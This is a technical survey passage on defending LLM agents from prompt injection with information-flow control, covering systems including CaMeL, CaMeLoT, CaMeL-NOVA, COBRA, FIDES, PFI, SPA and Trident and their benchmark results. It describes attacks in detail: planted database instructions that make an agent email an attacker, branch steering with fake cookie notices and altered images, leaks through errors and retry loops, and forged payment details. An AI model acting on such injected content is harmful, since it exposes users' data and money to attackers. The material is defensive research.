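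The seven-point difference in tasks solved is a poor guide to how an agent performs under strict policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With policy checks off, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. In another test they cite, CaMeL with policies completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks. Some of these losses might disappear in practice, because a user could approve a call that the policy blocked. But many of the benchmark's tasks require something a strict policy is meant to prevent, such as acting on instructions in a file that outsiders can edit.

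Fixing the program in advance lowers task completion even with policies off. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among several others. Across five models, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but still averaged 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program for data they have not seen.

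Garby and colleagues sorted the banking suite's 144 pairings of user task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the planning model from untrusted data is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test labels and policies. A near-perfect security score on the whole suite may therefore reflect the fixed program more than the tracking of data.

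### Decisions that reveal data

Labels that follow values from one variable to the next miss implicit flows, in which an action reveals data without containing it. For example, a plan might request a web page only if the user's bank balance exceeds $10,000.

The standard remedy is to label the current position in the program as well as the values. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks labels before it runs a plan, calculates the label of a step *s* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ as

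label(*s*) = pc ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ).

The symbol ⊔ combines labels into one that carries all their restrictions. The label pc, short for "program counter", is the label of the data that led the program to this step. Inside a condition or loop, pc takes on the label of the data that controls that condition or loop. In the bank example, the web request would inherit the restriction that only the user may see the balance, so the policy would block the request.

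CaMeL's designers looked for leaks of this kind in their own system. Narisetty and colleagues report that the designers demonstrated two and discussed a third. The first made a request to an outside server depend on private data. The second used errors. If private data determines whether a program fails, anyone who can see whether its later actions take place learns something about the data. The third depended on timing. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes the remedies. CaMeL's strict mode carries the label of a condition into the steps that depend on it, which deals with the first two leaks as the designers presented them. The timing leak needs a clock, which the interpreter does not provide.

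Another way to handle an error is to catch it and return it as an ordinary value, which the program can protect in the same way as the secret that caused the error. TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does this.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter still misses some implicit flows. The interpreter raises a variable's label when a secret condition causes the program to change the variable, but not when the condition causes the program to skip the change, even though the unchanged value also reveals whether the condition was true. This problem, known since the 1970s, arises in any system that tracks only the steps a program actually takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, accept the finding and acknowledge that their own extension of the interpreter has the same flaw.

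An outsider who can only edit Bob's notes would have trouble using these leaks, because they require a particular kind of program and the planning model writes the program without reading the notes. The danger is greater when the user's request happens to produce such a program, or when the planning model is untrustworthy. The leak that *PolicySniff* studies needs no special program. An observer who shares a graphics processor with the agent measures how the agent's work affects the observer's own work, and no interpreter can label that effect.

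### Where the labels stop

The interpreter tracks data only within the programs it runs. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for another, using a loop that runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on private data, but the loop does not track that dependence. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of one bit per run, but Garby and colleagues argue that CaMeL's loop could eventually reveal a whole secret by repeating the run. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that when an untrusted value was inserted into a piece of text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

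Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent collected information about job applicants from a database agent, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to email the attacker.

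The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message, which the receiving planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result, and the variables keep their labels. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. All the remaining successes under separate CaMeL came from untrusted text entering another agent's instructions. Results without CaMeL varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 accounted for much of the 12.9% rate, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The tests used no data-flow policies, so they do not show that multi-CaMeL would catch a false address.

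### Label creep

The more completely an interpreter tracks influence, the further labels spread. A summary of ten files, each open to a different group of people, may end up readable only by the user. Anything the agent writes from the summary has the same restriction, even if it uses only one harmless sentence. Security researchers call this buildup of restrictions label creep, and it causes the policy to block more and more harmless calls.

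Language models make the problem worse because it is hard to tell which part of the input influenced which part of the output. The basic planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each response the combined labels of every message and tool description the model received. This accounts for every possible influence, but it restricts a response even when most of the input had no effect on it. CaMeL reduces the problem somewhat because each call to the quarantined model receives only the text the program passes to it. Bob's address therefore takes on the label of the meeting notes but not the labels of other files the agent opened.

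Dividing the work among several agents can also keep labels apart. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language model. They generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, and marked some calls as sensitive. Once an agent received sensitive information, it stayed labeled sensitive. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

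Agents that could contact one another directly spread the label less than agents that passed messages through intermediaries. Loss fell as networks included more of the possible direct links (rank correlation −0.96). With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a network that routed everything through a central agent lost about five percentage points more than an ideal arrangement. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few of them both helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

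No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation was bound to support this conclusion because the agents had no way to lower a label. It also counted every sensitive call as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of them. The comparison between arrangements is therefore more informative than the total loss.

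*Sightline* (2026) reduces label creep by estimating which inputs actually influenced an output and keeping only their labels. In tests with an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels in almost all the attack cases, and no attacker's call got past a policy on trusted data. This makes the agent more useful, but it replaces a rule that always holds with an estimate that is sometimes wrong, and attackers may learn to look for the errors.

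### The LLMbda calculus and noninterference

CaMeL has no proof that its labels are complete, and its designers called formalizing it a "crucial direction" for later work. The LLMbda calculus of Garby and colleagues has such a proof. It labels every value and the conversation with the model, and its rules specify what happens to the labels at each step. It also has commands for saving and clearing a conversation, which let a program control isolation.

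They prove a form of noninterference, the general property that what an observer can see does not depend on what is hidden from that observer. Noninterference protects confidentiality when the hidden inputs are secrets, and integrity when they are untrusted data and the observer looks only at trusted results.

Two things complicate the definition. Language models respond at random, and some programs never finish. Let μ(*q*) be the probability that a program finishes with the outcome *q*, as the observer sees it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the program never reaches an outcome, perhaps because a policy check halted it. Now take two starting points that look the same to the observer, and call their probabilities μ₀ and μ₁. The theorem states that some function ω exists such that

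μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every outcome *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

Suppose an agent emails Bob with probability 0.9 and otherwise halts, and altering the notes lowers this probability to 0.7. The condition holds because ω can assign 0.9 to the email. If altering the notes instead made the agent email a stranger with probability 0.7 and never email Bob, ω would have to assign at least 0.9 to emailing Bob and at least 0.7 to emailing the stranger. These add up to more than one, so the theorem rules this case out. Hidden data may affect whether the program finishes, but it may not replace one visible result with another.

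Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. When both programs always finish, it requires μ₀ and μ₁ to be equal, much like the result Wu and colleagues proved for the steps of an f-secure plan. Otherwise, it allows the statistical distance between μ₀ and μ₁ to be as large as the average of the two programs' chances of not finishing.

The proof constructs ω by running a modified version of the program. As soon as a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, the modified version skips it and substitutes an empty value. It therefore behaves identically from both starting points. It is also at least as likely as the original to reach each visible outcome, because it only leaves out computations that might have failed to finish. Its outcome probabilities can therefore serve as ω for both starting points.

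TIPNI is stricter than CaMeL's control-flow integrity because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues note, it does not allow untrusted data to determine which branch runs if that changes a trusted result. Applied strictly, it would also prevent the Bob task, because the notes have to determine where the email goes. The calculus therefore includes a command, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If a program endorses an answer that can only be one of *n* categories, an attacker can influence the result by at most log₂ *n* bits. Endorsing a free-form address gives the attacker much more influence. The damage is limited, because by a second theorem secrets stay protected whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses.

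Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that runs the agents. The theorems assume that the tool developer has labeled every source correctly and placed a check before every sensitive action. The formal model also treats all data sources as part of the program, which real websites and mailboxes are not. The planning model may write endorsements into its plan. It does so before it sees any untrusted data, but the theorems don't prevent it from endorsing too much.

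The test agent, Randori, first rehearses its program in an artificial environment, so that errors caused by real data never influence the plan. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 18 for CaMeL with policies.

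Some of this advantage comes from allowing exceptions. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. With endorsement disabled, its score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26, still well above 18. Disabling endorsement also blocks the file attack, along with legitimate payments that a user might want to make the same way.

### CaMeLoT and checks before the plan runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so if the last call in a long plan breaks a rule, the agent has already carried out the earlier ones. CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, which makes them poorly suited to a rule such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses both problems by examining the whole program before any tool runs.

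It converts the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition a possible next step. It then checks the machine against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The letter A means "on every path", G means "at every point" and F means "eventually". A rule about recipients and the rule about tickets can be written as

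AG(send message ⇒ recipient trusted)

AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ticket or escalate it)).

One CaMeLoT example closely resembles the Bob task. A program reads messages from a channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends him a message. The machine has five states: a start, an end and one for each call. Because the address comes from the quarantined model, CaMeLoT marks it as untrusted. It follows this mark to the message's recipient and finds that the plan breaks the rule about recipients. A program called a model checker returns the path that led to the violation, and CaMeLoT uses it to ask the planning model for a better plan.

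There may be no better plan for Bob's document. If his address appears only in the meeting notes, every program that finds it will break the rule. CaMeL can compare the address with those the user trusts once the address is known, but CaMeLoT must run its check before then. If CaMeLoT can't establish in advance that data is trusted, it treats the data as untrusted. CaMeL handles the checks on who may read the data.

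CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools with side effects. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems without attacks on all 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan based on information available only at run time, such as who could read a file.

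In a second test, they wrote seven unsafe plans for a security analyst's agent, including one that isolated a computer before confirming it was the right one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test shows what temporal logic adds rather than how often an agent would need it.

When a plan passes, the model checker has shown that every path through the state machine obeys the rules. This result holds for the real program only if the state machine represents the program faithfully. CaMeLoT ignores what conditions and loops test, and treats every branch and any number of loop repetitions as possible. It may therefore reject a safe plan because of a path the program could never take. It also treats each tool as a black box, so it can show that the agent will ask for approval before isolating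 a computer, but not that anyone will approve the request.

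## Fixing the plan in advance for agents that operate a screen

CaMeL can check the email to Bob because the plan sends it through a function that takes the recipient and the attachment as arguments. Many agents have no such functions and instead use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This lets them work with programs that offer no tools for agents. Such an agent would send Bob's document by opening a mail page, typing an address and clicking a point on the screen.

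### Why clicks are hard to check and to plan

The last step of that task might be the call `click(640, 410)`. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, point out that a click at the same coordinates can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on what the page shows. A policy that receives only the coordinates cannot distinguish these actions. Provenance labels add little, because the coordinates of nearly every click come from a model that has processed the screen, so they would be labelled untrusted whether they were right or wrong.

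Planning is also difficult because many buttons appear only after earlier clicks. Ordinary agents, such as the browser agents to which *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control, therefore check the screen before every action. This exposes the model that chooses the actions to any advertisement, comment or message on the page. Isolating the planning model removes that exposure, but it then has to direct clicks on a screen it cannot see.

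### Writing the branches in advance

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that fixing the plan in advance is more feasible than it seems, because a planner can predict most of the situations that matter at any one step, even though a screen can be in a practically unlimited number of states. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, keeps CaMeL's interpreter and its isolated planning model, which writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. As the program runs, a quarantined model that can interpret images reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter uses the report to pick a branch.

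NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action". The program first asks for a description of the screen, then compares it with a guess written in advance, and only then clicks or types. Suppose the user wants this month's forecast for Manchester, and the weather page may show a cookie notice. A simplified plan might be:

```python
screen = describe_screen("What is on this page?")
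notice = verify(screen, "A cookie notice is visible")

if notice == "OK":
    button = find("button that accepts cookies")
    if button is None:
        button = find("button that closes the notice")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)

link = find("link to the monthly forecast")
if link is None:
    scroll_down()
    link = find("link to the monthly forecast")
if link is not None:
    click(link)
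```

If there is no notice, the interpreter skips the first block. Otherwise, the vision model supplies the position of a button and the interpreter clicks it. A comment on the page might contain an instruction to open the user's mailbox. The comment may mislead the vision model, but the model can only return a description, a verdict or a position, so it cannot add a step to the program.

The plan fails if the site does something the planner did not expect. If the site first asks visitors to choose a country, for example, neither search finds the link and the program ends without a forecast. Real plans therefore contain many more fallbacks. Foerster and colleagues also put common routines into the planner's standing instructions, such as dismissing cookie notices, checking whether a browser is already open and recovering from a click that had no effect.

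### Results on OSWorld

*OSWorld* is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux computer with a browser, office programs, an image editor and other common software. A script checks the computer's state at the end of each task. According to Epoch AI, most of the tasks take fewer than ten actions, many have somewhat ambiguous instructions, and about a tenth contain serious errors. Even these short tasks need much longer plans than the tasks in AgentDojo, where CaMeL calls named tools.

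| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, generic prompt | OSWorld, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given occasion. Only 9% of the branches in NOVA plans depend solely on values set within the plan, such as a loop counter, compared with 79% on AgentDojo. The rest of the NOVA branches depend on what the agent observes or whether an action worked.

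Foerster and colleagues ran most of their tests on tasks that an undefended agent had already solved once within 15 steps. They made one set of tasks for each of three agents: UI-TARS and OpenCUA, small open models trained to operate screens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each undefended agent scores 100% on its own set by construction, and each set leaves out the tasks its agent found hardest. In CaMeL-NOVA, these models only report what is on the screen, while a separate model does the planning.

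| Tasks | Vision model | Solved on first attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 solved by UI-TARS, generic prompt | UI-TARS | 4 | 11 | not run |
| The same 60, NOVA | UI-TARS | 25 | 35 | 39 |
| 76 solved by OpenCUA, NOVA | OpenCUA | 22 | 37 | 48 |
| 109 solved by Claude, NOVA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 57 | 62 |
| All 339 that a script can score, NOVA | UI-TARS | 51 | 77 | not run |

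In the first two rows, the method raised success within three attempts from 11 tasks to 35, but a user who asks only once gets the first-attempt rate. The figures for several attempts are upper bounds, because they count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes someone can always pick out the right one. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also have changed a file or sent a message before the next one starts.

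Both headline claims depend on repeated attempts. Foerster and colleagues report that isolation improved the performance of small models by up to 19%. That is a relative gain, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all 369 tasks, and it compares three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one by UI-TARS alone. (Both percentages include 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successful by default.) With one attempt each on the other 339 tasks, UI-TARS alone solved 60 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 51, even though a much larger model wrote CaMeL-NOVA's plans. The paper also claims that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this figure counts the 62 of 109 tasks solved within five attempts. On the first attempt, the figure is 28%.

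The planning model affected these results more than the vision model did. On the set of 60 tasks, swapping the vision model changed the number solved within five attempts from 39 to only 41. In a small comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the others solved between 4 and 6. One task, "Browse the natural products database", shows what weaker planners get wrong. It starts on a drug-information site, with the right page several menus down. The planner cannot see which site is open, and a plan by Gemini 3 Pro focused on searching the web for other databases the model had learned about in training instead of exploring the site.

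Undefended agents have improved a lot since these tests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark, while people managed about 72% in the original study. Better models also help agents with fixed plans, but these agents still trail undefended ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested COBRA, a later system that also commits to a branching plan, on a version of OSWorld with some added tools. Using Claude Sonnet 5 for both planning and vision, COBRA solved 140 of 361 tasks within five attempts, while the same model in an ordinary loop solved 184.

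A single attempt can also get some of the benefit of several if the planner writes five plans from the same request, each with a different strategy, and merges them into one program before anything runs. With GPT-5 planning and UI-TARS reading the screen, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. The planner must still predict what the screen will show, which presumably gets harder as tasks get longer. The workflows in *OSWorld2.0*, a newer benchmark, take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

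Planning once does at least use fewer tokens than planning step by step. On a 17-task sample, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, a system whose planner writes one step at a time without seeing untrusted results. That version used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planner the whole history again at every step. It solved 40 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks within five attempts, one more than CaMeL-NOVA, but only 20 on the first attempt, compared with CaMeL-NOVA's 25. To work on screens, it had to show the planner the yes-or-no results of its checks, so Foerster and colleagues capped the number of calls to limit how much information from the screen could reach the planner.

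### Branch steering

Any CaMeL plan with conditions is vulnerable to branch steering, the term Foerster and colleagues introduced for attacks that use false data to send execution down a harmful path the plan permits. Agents that operate a screen are especially exposed because most of their branches depend on what they observe.

In the weather example, the vision model might misidentify an advertisement as the cookie notice. The interpreter would then click it, and the agent would land on a site the attacker chose, even though every step was part of the plan. Foerster and colleagues did not use CaMeL's policies here because a click contains nothing meaningful for a policy to check.

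Foerster and colleagues tried two redundancy checks instead. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other adds a second vision model, usually from a different company. The first check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used fake cookie notices, and the second flagged 5 of 10 attacks that used a more advanced type of fake notice. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, nearly always because they mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. A second kind of attack, which used altered images, got past both checks even when they were tuned to favor security heavily over usefulness. Running both checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

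Zingrillo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, later measured branch steering on their own benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection against branch steering. But CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 prompt injections that the team took from OS-Harm, an independent benchmark of attacks on agents that operate a screen.

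The fixed plan still limits what an attacker can achieve, because no attack can add a call to the program. Foerster and colleagues rank attackers' goals by how much of the plan must already serve them. Sending the agent to another website, or making the task fail, can take a single false observation during a routine step. Diverting a payment requires a logged-in user, at least two false observations that are consistent with each other, and a plan that already includes a payment. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something private and sends something out.

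That last guarantee is weaker than it would be for named tools. Piet and colleagues object that fixing the program does not fix what a click does, because a false position can make a planned click activate something the planner never considered. Zingrillo and colleagues designed a group of attacks to produce actions outside the plan. CaMeL-NOVA should prevent such actions, yet 89% of the attacks from this group that were tested against it succeeded. Planned clicks in the wrong place could account for the figure, because the benchmark measures harmful outcomes rather than calls.

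### Checking what a click does

COBRA checks the requests the computer sends rather than the agent's clicks. When a click submits a payment, the browser sends a request that typically includes the operation, amount and recipient. Before the plan runs, the planning model specifies which sites the agent may contact in each branch and, where possible, which operations and values it may use. Software between the agent and the network blocks any request outside the current branch's limits. None of the 199 attacks in Zingrillo and colleagues' benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many harmless tasks as CaMeL-NOVA.

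The limits are only as precise as the available description of the website. COBRA needs a list of the site's operations to tell a comment from a change of settings, and few sites publish one. Without a list, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, COBRA without lists stopped all five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already using. With lists for the two sites involved, it stopped all 19. Rules about requests cannot catch two further attacks, which changed only the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post.

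COBRA also cannot enforce a price limit if the price appears on the screen but not in the request. Because a language model writes the limits, they may be wrong. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared the limits with their own annotations in 30 cases, 28 sets were correct, one blocked a legitimate operation, and one allowed an unauthorized operation.

Piet and colleagues propose giving the planner named operations with documented effects instead of clicks on websites. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that a planner could fix the program in advance for every one. For 81%, the program would not need a model to read the results. This assumes that each site offers a complete set of operations, but the existing programming interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports only a third of the tasks there.

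Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, filled such gaps by hand, partly by wrapping sequences of clicks in trusted functions. Their agent, Baya, solved 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1% for a browser agent that looked at the page before each step and 66.7% for one that could also call website operations. No attack in the WASP benchmark succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% and 16.2% succeeded against the other two, respectively. Baya took about five times as long as the first browser agent, averaging 327 seconds.

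These results suggest that fixing the plan reduces an agent's usefulness much less when the planner has operations with known effects. They do not cover outcome manipulation, in which false content makes the agent choose badly within its task, for example by buying a counterfeit. Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation from Baya's security goals.

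## Letting untrusted content change the plan within set limits

A plan written in advance can contain only actions that the planner anticipated, but for some requests, the necessary actions depend on text that someone else wrote. *Trident* (2026), which presents a design for such requests, gives the example of a user whose manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a team event's caterer with an invoice and a few other requests. The user tells the agent to handle the caterer's requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The planner cannot list the necessary actions until something has read the email, which an outsider wrote.

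An ordinary agent would read the email and act on it. If an attacker had added a line saying that the caterer's bank details had changed, the agent might pay the attacker. The attacker might also add a request for the list of attendees with their dietary and access needs, which a caterer could plausibly want. Fixing the plan before reading the email stops both attacks but leaves the task undone. Several systems instead let the planner use some information from the email without giving it unrestricted access to the text.

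### How much a request leaves to the content

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* formally defines data-dependent tasks. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when *d* is the data the agent can reach. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to *S*(*d*) for every possible *d*, and data-dependent otherwise. Sending Bob his document is data-independent because the same steps work whatever the meeting notes contain, as long as the plan refers to the address by name.

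By this definition, even a simple condition makes a task data-dependent. For example, a user may want a calendar event only if one of the last three emails contains a meeting request, so whether the right sequence includes creating an event depends on those emails. A CaMeL program can handle this with a single branch. The caterer's email is harder because the planner would need a branch for every combination of requests a caterer might make. In AgentDojo, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent, but only 5% of the office tasks are.

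*Trident* also distinguishes requests by how much they leave open. A request to email Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing open. The caterer request specifies the sender, the subject and the account, but not the actions. A request to "do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added. Limiting the content's influence is therefore most useful for requests like the caterer one, where the user's wording rules out some actions.

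### FIDES and answers too short to hold an instruction

FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It labels each piece of a tool result as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If showing a piece to the planner would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions, which the other party wrote.

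Hiding only some of the data from the planner can lead to odd decisions. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planner found a large payment, classified it as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules allowed this because the planner had used only trusted data.

When the planner needs hidden information, it can open the variable. Its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may refuse any consequential action from then on. Alternatively, the planner can have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The software enforces the format through constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating any text that does not fit. The meeting request takes five steps:

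1. Read the three emails, whose text goes into a variable.
2. Ask the isolated model whether any of them requests a meeting, allowing only yes or no.
3. Open the variable that holds the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, have the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

The planner receives information from the emails only in step 3, and that information is at most one bit. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text from it. A yes or no is too short to hold an instruction, but whoever writes the email still determines whether the event goes into the calendar and who is listed as a participant, because step 5 uses details taken directly from the email.

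FIDES also checks each answer separately and does not track how much information the answers carry together. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, and a planner that asked enough small questions could in principle receive a whole sentence. Published tests provide little evidence of how well short answers work in practice, because the designers of FIDES left constrained decoding out of the version they ran on AgentDojo, considering it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks.

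For confidential data, FIDES requires that everyone who receives a message be allowed to read all the data used to produce it. FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that for any given sequence of steps, secret data cannot change what an outsider observes. The guarantee does not cover implicit flows. The designers left this gap open because closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

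Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model, but developers can turn this off and rely only on the checks before each tool call. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts public bug reports with hiding turned off. If a planted instruction leads the agent to open a private file, FIDES treats the whole context as private and either blocks the agent from posting a public comment or asks a person to decide. This works only if the developer has labeled the file tool's results, because FIDES treats unlabeled results as trusted and public.

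### Prompt Flow Integrity and text the user releases

Some tasks need more than short answers. If a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, the planner needs the commands in the guide. In Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system by Kim and colleagues, the trusted part normally receives only identifiers for untrusted data, and the less privileged untrusted part does any reading. When the trusted part needs instructions from the data, it requests an answer of a special type called a prompt. The software shows the user the answer and its source. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted part's context unchanged.

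Untrusted text cannot trigger this request on its own, because the trusted part makes the request before reading any of the text. But after the user approves, PFI treats the text as trusted and no longer limits its influence on the plan. A user who approves a guide containing a malicious command has in effect given the guide's writer the trusted part's permissions.

PFI issues a separate alert when untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted part could not perform itself. Emailing a summary of web news triggers this alert, but emailing entries from a calendar the user has marked as trusted does not. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call.

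Kim and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against PFI on AgentDojo or on a set of operating-system tasks. But they counted an attack as stopped whenever the system warned the user, so the result does not show how often real users would have let the attack proceed. PFI also failed some tasks that an ordinary agent completed. In more than half of these failures, the model used the identifiers incorrectly, which newer models might do less often.

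### SPA and results from earlier requests

Untrusted content can also affect a plan long after the agent reads it. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, then on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An instruction planted in the invoice could have no effect until the planner reads the stored copy on Tuesday. A false account number could do harm even if no planner reads it.

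SPA stores each result as a value, its labels and a description. Later planners see only the description, which covers the data's format, what it represents and why the agent obtained it. The earlier planner wrote the last two before any tool ran, so the invoice could not influence them. Tuesday's plan can retrieve the invoice by reference, and the software then restores its labels from Monday.

For each request, the planner writes one complete plan, and the software checks all of it before any tool runs. Each tool has a minimum trust level and a maximum confidentiality level for its inputs. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects a plan that pays the account named in the stored invoice. It also rejects a plan in which an untrusted email decides whether to make the payment, even if the account itself is trusted.

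If SPA rejects a plan, the request fails, and the planner receives no explanation and cannot retry. This avoids the kind of leak that CaMeL's retry loop allows. SPA is less strict about what it shows the user, replacing a forbidden item with a marker and displaying the rest.

Enforcing the strict trust rule with label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-5.4-nano completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks pass outside data to sensitive tools. Hiding the stored values caused much less difficulty, as a planner can usually find the right result from its description. *SPA* also tested tasks split into successive requests. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them.

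These tests provide much weaker evidence of protection from delayed attacks. Even when later planners could read the stored values and the label checks were off, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the values were hidden. The attacks came from AgentDojo and were not designed to wait for a later request.

### Trident's three models

SPA could not complete the caterer task under its strict trust rule, because the email has to influence a payment. Trident allows this influence but limits its total amount over the task. It uses three language models, which may be copies of the same one, and a reference monitor made of ordinary software.

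| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request, tool descriptions, limited answers and names of stored values | Questions and proposed tool calls |
| Data model | Untrusted text, one question and a fixed format | An answer in that format |
| Policy model | The user's request, tool descriptions and the administrator's rules | Rules for this task |
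| Reference monitor | The output of all three models and all tool results | A decision on each output |

When the agent opens the caterer's email, the planning model receives a sealed handle, which is a name that shows where the value came from and whether it is trusted, but not its contents or length. The planning model can put the handle in a later tool call or send the data model a question about it. The data model has no tools and starts each question with an empty context. If the answer format allows only a limited set of answers, the monitor may show the answer to the planning model. Open-ended answers, including email and web addresses, come back as sealed handles.

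The policy model writes the initial rules before the agent opens the email. It never receives the planning model's later proposals, because the email may have influenced them and could then influence the rules. If the user later asks to change the rules, the policy model drafts the change from the user's words, and the monitor checks the draft before the user confirms it.

### Rules with a blank for the caterer's account

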